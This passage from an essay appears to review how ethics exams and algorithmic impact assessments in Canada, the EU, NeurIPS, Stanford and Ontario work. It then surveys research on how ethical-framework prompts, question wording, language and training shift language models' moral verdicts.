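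Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave employers involved in scandals, including Wells Fargo after its staff opened fraudulent accounts. Their departures also predicted future scandals at other firms, so a regulator could treat these departures as an early warning. This benefit of ethics training is awkward for the firm itself, which may lose the people most likely to have objected.

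## Impact assessments for AI systems and AI research

Unlike the financial advisers' exam, an impact assessment must be completed for each project. Governments have used such assessments widely since the United States passed its National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, and have extended them to privacy, human rights, police technology and now AI. Supporters expect assessments to make people think about harms while they can still change the design, and to give outsiders a written record of what those people decided and why.

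Both benefits depend on who does the assessment, when they do it, and what happens if the answers are bad. Four AI assessment schemes differ on all three.

| Scheme | When | Who fills it in | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | At the design stage and again before launch | The department that will use the system | A score that determines which safeguards apply |
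| The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment | Before first use | The organization that will use the system | A regulator receives the results |
| Broader-impact statements at NeurIPS, an AI conference | With a finished paper | The paper's authors | Readers see the statement |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Before a grant is paid | The researchers, with comments from a panel | No money until the review is complete |

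### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's directive on automated decisions, in effect since April 2019, requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) for systems that make or support decisions about people's rights and interests, such as who gets a work permit or a benefit. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Questions in an early version included who collected the training data and whether the system can override human decisions, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*.

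Each answer earns points, and more risk points mean a higher-risk system.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The system's impact level depends on its total score as a percentage of the maximum, 169. Level I (up to 25%) means little or no impact, Level II (26–50%) moderate, Level III (51–75%) high and Level IV (76–100%) very high.

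This is a scored matrix like the hospital team's, and its weights matter just as much. A system that gets the worst possible score on all 20 impact questions and zero everywhere else has 52 points, or 31%, and counts as moderate. A system that gets the worst possible score everywhere except on data has 114 points, or 67%, which still isn't enough for Level IV. Real systems rarely look like this, because a system that decides about people nearly always uses their personal information. But when points are added together, a very serious harm in one area can still produce a middling total.

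The instructions also tell departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This makes sense for the questions about safeguards, since a department shouldn't get credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it is backwards for the questions about risk, because a department that investigates a danger and finds it gets a higher risk score than one that never looked.

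### One point on the safeguards

The 41 questions about safeguards are worth up to 77 points. A department that scores at least 80% on them can deduct 15% from its raw risk score, and one that scores lower can't deduct anything.

Suppose a department is building a system to screen benefit applications. The system has 93 risk points, which is 55% of the maximum and puts it in Level III. Its safeguards earn 61 of 77 points, or 79%, just short of the 80% needed for a 15% deduction from the risk score. Then someone on the team reconsiders an answer, perhaps about the appeals process, and finds one more point, which brings the safeguards to just over 80%. The risk score falls to 93 × 0.85 ≈ 79 points, or 47%, and the system drops to Level II.

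The same deduction moves any system with a raw score between 51% and about 58% from Level III to Level II. It also moves systems between 76% and about 88%, roughly half the range of the top category, from Level IV to Level III.

The level determines what the department has to do. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, before amendments in 2025, included these duties.

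| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts consulted | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Who makes the final decision | Can be the system | Can be the system | A human | A human |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
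| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Under those rules, the extra point would have let the department turn down applications without a human making the final decision and without asking its top official for approval.

The deduction is defensible. A system with good audit trails, bias testing and a working appeals process is less dangerous than one without them, and the deduction gives departments a reason to add them. Scoring 62 out of 77 also takes some work, and departments must be ready to produce evidence if someone asks. If a department adds safeguards later because its level requires them, the level doesn't drop unless the department completes a new assessment.

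The department scores itself, and a better appeals process doesn't obviously make up for removing the human decision-maker. The 80% cutoff makes the self-scoring problem worse because it gives a team just below it a reason to find one more favorable answer, which would change what the team has to do. Researchers could check for this in the published assessments. If teams are adjusting their answers, unusually many safeguard scores should fall just above 80% and unusually few just below.

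Requiring a human decision-maker isn't a complete safeguard. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who worked on the policy at the Treasury Board Secretariat, warn about automation bias, the tendency to treat a computer's output as objective. An official who approves whatever the system recommends meets that requirement but adds little protection.

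The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a system that helps staff manage a backlog of claims by prioritizing active ones. The system scored 30 risk points and 29 safeguard points, received no deduction, and was rated Level I. If a client asks about their file, officers go ahead with the recalculation. This protects people who know to ask, but the department didn't have to post a notice about the system because it was rated Level I.

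### Late, missing and unpunished

Early compliance was poor. Bitar and colleagues counted five published AIAs since the directive took effect. They suggest this was because the directive covered only systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, the pandemic had taken up staff time, and some institutions may not have known about the rule. Kaye (2024) reports in *AI Governance on the Ground* that there were 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

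Comparing that count with the 409 systems listed in the federal government's AI register when it came out in November 2025 doesn't give a compliance rate. The two counts are more than a year apart, and many of the 409 systems probably don't make or support the kind of decision that requires an AIA. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that 86% of them are for internal use. To calculate a compliance rate, somebody would have to go through the register and work out which systems needed an assessment.

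Timing is a clearer problem. Bitar and colleagues report that departments published some AIAs only after the systems were in use. The directive didn't yet say when to publish, and the Secretariat had only encouraged departments to do so before launch. A later version of the directive required it.

The best-known late assessment is for ArriveCAN, the app that Canada introduced for travelers during the pandemic. A witness told a parliamentary committee that the only algorithmic impact assessment they knew of came a year and a half after the app did (testimony on openparliament.ca). The witness said the government should also have reassessed the app after significant updates, but it released the new versions without doing so, and one of them caused a glitch. An assessment that late can still lead to repairs, but it can't help anyone decide whether to launch the app or how to design the first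 version.

Departments that missed the deadline were unlikely to be punished. Penalties for breaking the directive can range from extra training to fines for individuals, but the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action when Bitar and colleagues wrote.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official approve each algorithmic impact assessment and, before launch, sign a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview of these summaries. Signing would make one person answerable, which may lead that person to take more care. But the official would be signing a favorable conclusion about a system that their own program is waiting for.

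None of these counts shows whether an assessment changed or stopped a project. Canada could find out with little extra work, because departments are supposed to complete the AIA twice, once at the start of the design phase and once before launch. They publish the second as the final result. If they published both, outsiders could see which answers had changed and check whether the system had changed too. This would help them tell whether a score fell because of a real improvement, such as no longer collecting people's medical history, or because the team described the same system more generously.

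### Who checks the answers

The quality of a self-assessment depends on who fills it in. Benoit Deshaies, who helped to run the AIA at the Treasury Board Secretariat, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. IT departments did many of the early ones, and he doubted that technical staff without a background in law or human rights were equipped to do them. He and his colleague Dawn Hall say that AIAs get better when departments bring in lawyers and people who know the subject. Departments don't have to consult the Secretariat's team, though Deshaies thinks it helps when they do. His view is informed, but he is describing a program he helped to run.

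For Levels II to IV, outside experts provide another check. At first the directive didn't specify whether they had to review a system before launch, and it didn't require departments to publish the findings. The review must now take place before launch, and departments must publish at least a summary. Departments still choose their own reviewers, according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025). In its fourth review, the Secretariat proposed that reviewers examine the AIA as well as the system. That would be valuable, because an expert who only tests the software may not notice that the department gave itself too much credit for consultation.

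The questionnaire has grown from 51 questions about risk and 34 about safeguards in late 2024 to 65 and 41 now. Some of the new questions cover things a team could easily miss, such as whether a variable stands in for race or disability. If most people in an area belong to the same ethnic group, for example, their postal code may work as a measure of ethnicity even though nobody entered it as one. A team that learns this from the questionnaire can remove the variable or test its effect.

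Other proposed additions invite teams to defend their system. One proposed question was whether the system's effectiveness in meeting clients' needs exceeds its potential impacts. A team that has spent a year on a system will rarely answer no. The section on reasons for automation has a similar problem. Bitar and colleagues wanted it because departments sometimes adopted AI for its popularity and innovative image, without a clear need. Asking for reasons is a fair response, but a department that bought a system because it was fashionable can easily write afterwards that it needed to cut waiting times, and the reader can't tell from the form which reason came first.

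To test how much this matters, researchers could give two groups of officials the same description of a system and have both complete the AIA. They would tell one group that the department is considering the system, and the other that it has already signed the contract. The contract doesn't change how risky the system is for the people it will be used to judge, so if the second group found fewer risks and more safeguards, the officials would be adjusting their answers to fit a decision already made.

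### Europe's version has no score

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment for many systems that the law classes as high-risk. The requirement applies to public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

Before using the system, the organization must describe how and for how long it will use it, and which groups of people it is likely to affect. It then identifies the specific risks of harm to those groups, explains how humans will oversee the system, and says what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends the results to a regulator. In similar cases, the organization can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the company that supplied the system.

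A bank that wants to use AI to decide who gets a loan might find that the system often turns down recent immigrants because they have short credit histories. Under Canada's scheme, reporting this would add points and might automatically trigger extra duties. Article 27 has no points, so the bank has no reason to look for a more favorable answer to stay under a threshold. But admitting the problem doesn't trigger any particular safeguard either. The bank has to say what it would do about the harm, but the article doesn't require it to wait for the regulator's approval.

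CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) tries to address this weakness. CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, wants people to be able to challenge an assessment's results and hold organizations accountable when their systems don't meet its recommendations. It also wants regulators to step in before harm occurs, and argues that public participation will need its own funding. If the bank invites comments but pays nobody for their time, it will probably hear from trade associations and few recent immigrants.

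### Finished papers and unpaid grants

AI researchers have tried assessing impact both at the start and at the end of a project. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, good and bad. Researchers had finished their experiments by the time they submitted a paper, so the statement could hardly affect how they had done them. It could still have led someone to withhold dangerous code or think differently about the next project.

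Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos analyzed a sample of the 2020 statements. Authors wrote about topics including bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some recommended ways to limit the harm. We can learn from such a study what researchers are willing to mention, but not whether they had thought of it before the deadline or did anything about it afterwards. In 2021 the conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which includes a question about whether authors have discussed possible negative effects on society. Authors can answer that honestly in seconds, and readers learn even less about their decisions from the answer than they did from a paragraph.

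Stanford's Ethics and Society Review comes much earlier. Researchers who apply to participating grant programs write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty from different disciplines responds, and may go back and forth with the researchers until it is satisfied. The researchers get no money until they have completed the process.

Bernstein and colleagues, who set up the review, evaluated its first year with an AI grant program. In their survey, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%), and all of them were willing to do it again. The panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups and dual use, meaning that other people could use the research to cause harm.

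That result is encouraging, but it comes from researchers whose next grant the same panel might review. "Influenced" could mean that a team gave up on collecting faces from the internet or added a sentence about fairness. The interval is also so wide that the share of researchers who felt any influence could be anywhere from a little over a third to more than three quarters. Stanford could get a better answer by keeping each team's original proposal and checking a year later what the team had built. Readers who didn't know which projects had been reviewed could judge whether the risks had become smaller. They would also need to look at similar projects that weren't reviewed, because research plans often change for other reasons.

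Stanford's scheme differs from the NeurIPS statement in its timing, outside panel and control over funding, so a better result wouldn't show which difference was responsible. The timing presumably matters a lot, since changing a plan is easier than repeating an experiment. Tying funding to the review at least ensures that researchers take part, though they may also learn which sentences get a proposal approved.

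### When the gatekeeper lets everyone in

The power to refuse is useful only if someone is prepared to use it. Ontario, Canada's most populous province, has its own rules for AI. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how public agencies chose suppliers of AI scribes, programs that listen to a doctor and patient and write the medical notes.

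Suppliers were supposed to submit two assessments, one of security threats and one of privacy risks. Five of the 20 approved suppliers hadn't submitted them, and 11 hadn't provided any independent audit report or security certification. The evaluators had also noticed that most of the approved suppliers' programs produced notes with mistakes, including invented information.

The agencies had a requirement, a deadline and the authority to refuse the suppliers, but they approved them anyway. In this case the assessments didn't even serve to justify the decision, because the agencies approved a quarter of the suppliers without them. A patient whose notes list a drug she never took would have been better off if somebody had refused to continue until the documents arrived.

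Ontario's procedure for AI projects within its ministries looks stronger. A ministry fills in a workbook, one committee considers the risks, and a second body gives approval. However, the province hadn't decided who would follow up on projects afterwards, or when. A ministry could promise in the workbook to test its system for bias every six months, and nobody would be responsible for checking that it did.

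### Are late assessments just paperwork?

Critics object that departments assess their own systems and finish the assessment late. By then, a department may have signed a contract, trained its staff and told a minister that the system will be ready by spring. Finding a serious problem would embarrass the people filling in the form, and they can avoid that without lying. They can describe a risk as moderate, count a meeting with another department as consultation, and mention a human reviewer without mentioning that she has two minutes per case.

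Kaye also points out that a score can give people more confidence in a system than the answers behind it justify, especially if they don't know how the score works. Someone who reads "Level II" may take it as a finding about the system, when it partly reflects how the department answered 106 questions.

Das and colleagues are harsher about Canada's AI register, which they think risks turning accountability into a performance. In their reading, the entries describe what each system can do but give little information about how much discretion officials have, how officials are trained, or how uncertain the results are. They call this visibility without the ability to contest anything. They studied the register's text, not how people use it, so they can't rule out that someone has used it to challenge a decision. The register also describes systems rather than assessing them, but the criticism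 applies to any published assessment that leaves out what an affected person would need for an appeal.

Immigration lawyers provide good evidence on the other side. According to Kaye, the immigration department's AIAs are the main public source of information about the automated systems that affect their clients. William Tao, a lawyer who had criticized the AIA process, was surprised when the department released a further document with its assessment of a tool that sorts applications for an international youth work program. The document analyzed the tool's effects by gender and age, and it helped lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorized applicants. Lawyers had asked for such documents before, with little success.

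That improves accountability, even if the assessment changed nothing about the tool. A lawyer who knows that country of origin matters can ask whether it should, and can look for clients it has harmed. Kaye doesn't describe anyone overturning a refusal this way, so the gain so far is in what lawyers know. This information came from a supplementary document that the department rarely releases, which suggests that the standard form left out some of what people most needed.

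The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* defends impact assessments more generally. The institute, a British research organization, worked with the National Health Service's AI Lab to try them in health care, and considers them a useful step toward putting principles into practice. Its argument is strongest for an assessment that starts before a hospital adopts a system and continues while the system is in use. If a team learns at the design stage that its software misses skin cancer in people with dark skin, it can collect more images. If it learns this only a week before launch, it has to delay the release or add a warning label.

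In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) ask how organizations respond to the evidence an assessment produces. They describe a community-based assessment of a pilot of computer vision, software that interprets images, in San José, California. A front-page newspaper article about the pilot appeared during the assessment. If a city changes its plans after such coverage, it is hard to tell whether the residents' evidence or the article persuaded it. The two can also work together, since an assessment gives reporters a document to quote.

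### Comparing projects with and without an assessment

The Canadian counts, the Ontario audit and the Stanford survey have no comparison group, so they can't show how much an assessment changes decisions. A government could test this fairly, without leaving risky systems unassessed, by randomly choosing half of its new projects to complete the assessment before they pick a supplier, while the others complete it at the usual time. Experts who don't know which group a project belongs to could then compare the finished systems.

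Evaluators of early impact assessment should measure how often a system wrongly refuses applications, whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others, and how long mistakes take to correct, because these matter to the people affected. If early assessment produced longer lists of risks but equally faulty systems, it would have improved the paperwork and not the decisions. Evaluators should also count the projects that departments abandoned. If that number rose, they would need to find out why, because a department might drop a useful system to avoid the work of assessing it.

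Large companies could run this kind of test sooner than most governments. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, carried out 107 assessments with people who build recommendation, personalization and subscription systems. They note that the industry lacks standard methods and that researchers know little about the experience of the people doing the assessments. With that many projects, a company could also vary who does the scoring. Developers would rate the risks of their own product in half of the teams, and colleagues with no stake in the launch would do it in the other half, using the same questions and documents. If the colleagues gave consistently higher risk scores, the company would know roughly how much its developers' interest in launching was affecting their answers. It could then check complaints after launch to see whose ratings were more accurate.

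## What ethical-framework prompts do to a language model's verdicts

Researchers can give a language model the same case repeatedly, with and without a framework, and each attempt starts with no memory of the earlier ones. Tests on people have to compare groups instead, because nobody can come to the same case fresh a second time. Repeated tests on a model make it easy to find out whether a framework changes its verdicts, but not whether the new verdicts are better.

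A framework prompt is a set of instructions that a user or developer gives the model along with the case. Here is an invented example:

> Before you give a verdict, list everyone this decision will affect and the duties the decision-maker owes to each of them. Then describe the likely consequences of each option. Weigh all of this, recommend one option, and name the consideration that decided it.

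A model given this prompt has to weigh several considerations, but the prompt doesn't specify how much weight each should get. For the elderly patient who wants to go home, the model could complete every step and recommend either home or the nursing facility. A user can also name a single theory for the model to apply, such as utilitarianism, or a developer can train the model to reason by a theory without instructions in the prompt.

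The right test for an ethical prompt depends on its instructions. A prompt to apply utilitarianism succeeds if the model's verdicts are utilitarian, whether or not utilitarianism is right. Because a prompt to weigh everything sets no such target, researchers usually compare the resulting verdicts with people's.

### Explaining first, with and without a theory

In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) made that comparison with 12 openly downloadable models. The models chose between two verdicts on each case in four datasets, and the researchers varied the prompt. In the simplest prompt, they asked only for a verdict, and in another they asked the model to explain its reasoning first. In a third, they added a framework that combined the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten universal values with care ethics, which emphasizes empathy and duties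 within relationships. In the last, they named no ethical theory and asked the model to reason from first principles, deriving its conclusion from basic premises and definitions.

Asking the model for an open-ended explanation before its verdict raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over asking for a verdict alone. A first-principles prompt raised it by 7.3 points. The prompt combining Schwartz's values with care ethics had the most ethical content, but it raised accuracy by only 3.7 points, hardly more than the open-ended request.

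Chakraborty and colleagues chose that prompt by testing 32 pairings of a value system with an ethical theory on two of the models, using the same four datasets, and keeping the pairing that scored highest. They chose first principles from six reasoning strategies in the same way. Selecting prompts by their scores on the test questions tends to inflate those scores, so both prompts might do less well on new cases.

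The researchers write in one place that smaller models gained most and in another that larger ones did. Simple averages of their results show little difference by size. (These averages come out slightly lower overall than the researchers' own estimates for two of the prompts.)

| Average gain over a verdict-only prompt, in points | 5 small models | 4 medium models | 3 large models |
|---|---|---|---|
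| Explain first | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Schwartz's values and care ethics | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| First principles | 7.4 | 7.0 | 6.6 |

Some scores fell under the structured prompts, which the overall averages don't show. On a dataset about duties, the models averaged 63.5% when they explained first and 61.4% with Schwartz's values and care ethics. Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 63% to 56%. Perhaps a framework built around relationships distracted the models from questions about rules. In one example the researchers discuss, a model gave the expected verdict under both simple prompts but missed it under both structured ones. They think it applied abstract principles too rigidly and neglected the practical and personal side of the case.

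### What accuracy means here

"Accuracy" in this study means agreement with each dataset's labels, most of which record human judgments. In the largest dataset, with more than 18,000 test items, the language model GPT-4 produced the labels and people then checked them, so a higher score there partly means closer agreement with GPT-4.

The labels come from outside the prompts, so moving toward them is an improvement in a limited sense. But if 60 out of 100 people would send the elderly patient home and 40 would choose the facility, the dataset records only "home", and a model that sides with the 40 is marked wrong. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared verdicts with a reference answer. They object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. They would rather check whether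 a model stays within the range of reasonable verdicts, gives good reasons and treats similar cases alike.

### One trolley, ten sets of instructions

Even if agreement with people is a doubtful target, researchers can still test whether a model follows the theory it is given. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 trolley problems, some of them absurd, such as a choice between a cat and five lobsters. The models were current in mid-2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played an ethics expert and had to answer yes or no to whether to pull the lever. The researchers posed every problem under each of nine named perspectives and once without one.

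They also compared the answers with millions of votes people had cast online on the same problems. A distance of zero in the last column means the models' answers match the votes exactly.

| Perspective named in the prompt | Pulled the lever | Distance from public votes |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 0.82 |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 0.73 |
| Altruism | 76% | 0.72 |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | 0.68 |
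| None | 66% | 0.76 |
| Deontology (duties and rules) | 63% | 0.77 |
| Egoism | 61% | 0.76 |
| Safety first | 44% | 0.75 |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 0.74 |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 0.78 |

Some perspectives changed the models' verdicts substantially. Models told to value family loyalty sacrificed five strangers to save a best friend in 81% of answers, compared with 13% under fairness, even though a friend isn't family. They also accepted a bribe in 75% of answers, but never did so when the prompt named no perspective. Deontology hardly changed how often models pulled the lever, and 14% of the explanations under it contradicted the model's own answer, the highest rate for any perspective.

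The changes in verdicts were much larger than any gain in agreement with the public. Under the utilitarian perspective, the models pulled the lever 16 percentage points more often and agreed less with the public's votes. The fairness perspective brought them closest to those votes but barely changed how often they pulled the lever, presumably because changes in different cases canceled out. Pulling the lever isn't always the utilitarian choice in these problems, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how well the models applied each theory. Each model answered each problem only once per perspective, so the perspective's effect can't be separated from chance variation in a single answer.

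A model that follows instructions this readily is equally useful for seeing what different theories imply and for justifying a decision already made. The manager who wants to pay the minister's bribe no longer has to build her own argument. She can name one theory after another until the model produces an answer in favor of paying, then send her colleagues only that answer.

### When the wording does the work

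Models' verdicts also change with the wording of the question, and researchers can mistake this for a difference in moral theory. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, gave far more utilitarian answers to trolley problems than GPT-4o, which doesn't. They wondered whether better reasoning makes models more utilitarian. For *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), Himmelreich repeated their test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models, then changed the wording.

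In the original wording, the user reminds the model that it knows the trolley problem and asks "Should I pull the lever?" One new version describes the case in full instead of naming it. Another asks whether pulling the lever is morally permissible. Himmelreich gave each model each version 100 times, and did the same for the footbridge case, where the choice is whether to push the man.

| Share of answers that favor saving the five | Original wording | Case described | "Is it permissible?" |
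|---|---|---|---|
| Lever: GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Lever: GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lever: o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lever: o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| Footbridge: o3-mini (reasoning) | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| Footbridge: o3 (reasoning) | 5% | 43% | 9% |

GPT-4o scored low on the lever because 69% of its answers under the original wording were refusals or gave no clear verdict, not because of a commitment to duties. Himmelreich concludes that the request for personal advice had triggered its safety training. When reworded prompts avoided this problem, GPT-4o favored pulling the lever as consistently as the reasoning models did. On the footbridge, the reasoning models tended to give more utilitarian answers, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the wording.

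The difference between "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" could explain GPT-4o-mini's jump in the footbridge case, since a person may think an act is allowed without recommending it. It can't explain GPT-4o's change in the lever case, because a full description of the case was enough to produce that change. GPT-4o-mini also kept answering "Yes" in the lever case even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of yes and no, so its perfect utilitarian record may be little more than a tendency to answer "Yes".

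GPT-4o favored pulling the lever in 30% of answers on March 5 and 14% on March 14, even though the prompt and the model version were the same. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed the software around the model, such as its safety filters.

Tests of framework prompts need to allow for the effect of wording. Suppose a prompt about duties lowers a model's approval of some act from 60% to 45%, but rewordings that don't mention duties produce approval rates anywhere from 40% to 75%. The 15-point drop would be poor evidence that the model had considered duties. Ding and colleagues avoided most refusals by ordering the models to answer, but they used a single instruction template. A better test would present each framework in several wordings and repeat every combination on different days.

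The language of the question also affects a model's verdicts. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models in six languages, and the updated study includes Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, both from 2026. On cases that native speakers had judged in each language, the models' agreement with those speakers was 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the gap may reflect the models' weaker Hindi rather than different morals.

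Farid and colleagues also had another model classify the ethical theories in Qwen3.5-27B's explanations. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where duty-based reasoning was most common. They conclude that the models' reasoning varied less between languages than their verdicts did. If so, the theory a model usually cites is a poor guide to its verdicts.

### Training a model on a theory

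Instead of relying on a prompt, a developer can train the model to follow an ethical framework. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow utilitarian, duty-based and virtue ethics. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers, a rule scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

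Each scenario offered two actions. An and Du had Claude Sonnet 4 reason by each theory and choose the action that theory favored, so "utilitarian" in this study means what Claude Sonnet 4 picked when told to think like a utilitarian. They kept 171 scenarios in which the theories disagreed, and used 119 for training and 50 for testing. The test instructions didn't mention any theory.

| Score for the target theory | Before training | Best score during training |
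|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Duties | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The shift toward utilitarianism is too large to dismiss, and it appeared on scenarios the model hadn't seen. But 0.964 is a relative score, not the share of the model's verdicts that were utilitarian. An and Du first calculate *s*, the share of scenarios in which the model picks a theory's action. They then divide exp(*s*/τ) for each theory by the total for all three, so the scores add up to 1. A smaller τ widens the gaps between scores. If τ is 0.1, for example, a model that picks one theory's action 10 percentage points more often than each of the other two gets a score of about 0.58 for that theory, and a lead of 40 points gives about 0.96.

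An and Du also reported the best score each model reached on the 50 test scenarios at any point in training. The duty-based model peaked halfway through and then got worse, so its final version scored lower than the table shows.

Training on virtue ethics only lowered the model's score, so its best result came before training. An and Du attribute this to the model's initial preference for virtue ethics, which left less to gain. That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why the score fell, and a score of 0.586 still left plenty of room for improvement.

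The scoring rule bears on rationalization because it rewarded the model for using a theory's vocabulary, whether or not the words had anything to do with its choice. The model earned 3 points for choosing the target theory's action and lost 1 for choosing the other. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points. The choice still counted for more than the vocabulary, since a correct choice with none of the listed words earned 3 points and an incorrect one with the full bonus earned 1.

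A shift toward a theory isn't necessarily an improvement either. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but will soon fight again. The answer labeled utilitarian is to kill him, which would be a war crime.

### Writing the weights down or setting them inside the model

Many people would want a mixture of ethical theories. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) compared two ways of getting one, using older open models and 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The first method states the weights in the prompt, such as 70% utilitarian and 30% deontological. The second changes the model's internal activity while it writes.

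To do this, they looked for layers where the two theories rely on the same components and then branch apart. Blocking one branch made the model favor the other theory. By comparing the model's activity with each branch blocked, they found one direction of activity associated with utilitarian reasoning and another with deontology. For a 70–30 mixture, they made the smallest change that set the balance between the two directions at odds of 7 to 3.

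They measured the result by how likely the model was to begin its reasoning with "From a utilitarian" instead of "From a deontological" perspective.

| Utilitarian weight requested | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, weights in the prompt | 91% | 76% | 37% | 10% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B, internal change | 72% | 62% | 51% | 41% | 29% |
| Vicuna-7B, weights in the prompt | 99% | 99% | 89% | 75% | 44% |
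| Vicuna-7B, internal change | 77% | 57% | 52% | 42% | 32% |

Across all tested weights, from 0% to 100%, the prompted versions missed the target by an average of 15 points for Llama and 17 for Vicuna. With internal changes, the average errors were 2 and 5 points.

Whether the prompts failed depends on what the weights mean. A committee that gives duties 60% of the weight presumably wants duties to come first in every case, not a utilitarian analysis in 40% of cases. Llama's prompted answers are fairly close to this, since it usually named whichever theory had more weight. Vicuna's are harder to defend, because it named utilitarianism 75% of the time when deontology had the greater weight.

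Yuan and colleagues' measure also records only the name of the theory. A model could switch from utilitarian to deontological language in every case and still recommend the same actions. To see whether internal changes affect decisions, researchers would have to record the verdict at each setting, preferably in dilemmas where the two theories imply different actions.

### Issues that nobody points out

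All of these models had an advantage over a busy doctor or software developer, because someone had already told them there was a moral problem and supplied the relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues found the same thing in almost all of the 69 papers they surveyed, which date from 2020 to 2025, and compare it to "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model". By their count, only Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) gave models a raw stream of information and had them pick out the morally relevant details.

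A third of the papers assessed how well models weigh the relevant features of a case, but some of these only altered a detail and checked whether the answer changed. Only three tested whether a model can recognize when it needs more information. A model advising on the elderly patient should ask whether anyone could stay with her at home, but most tests don't let it ask questions.

Good scores on prepared dilemmas can't show whether models notice ethical issues on their own. Snoswell and colleagues suggest testing this with the long, messy records that AI agents produce as they work, without cutting them down to the moment when something goes wrong. They cite work by Kilov and colleagues (2025) on identifying and weighing moral features as a step in that direction.

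A framework prompt might help a model notice ethical problems more than it helps with verdicts, since a model told to list everyone affected may find people it would otherwise have ignored. But the instruction also gives the model a hint that there is something to find. To test the effect, researchers could give a model 200 workplace emails and ask it to draw up a meeting schedule. In half of the trials, one email would reveal that a colleague had faked a safety inspection. The researchers could compare how often the model raises the problem with and without standing instructions to consider duties and affected parties. They would also have to count false alarms in the harmless sets of emails, because a model that raises ethical issues indiscriminately would easily do well on the trials with a faked inspection.

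### OpenAI's turn toward values

Developers can't write a prompt for every situation, so a model's default behavior matters more as it takes on longer tasks. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, revises the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

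The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five values: serving what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and caring about those affected. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. The list resembles Beauchamp and Childress's four principles of medical ethics, but it comes with more guidance on handling conflicts. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and a chain of command sets out which instructions apply when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things.

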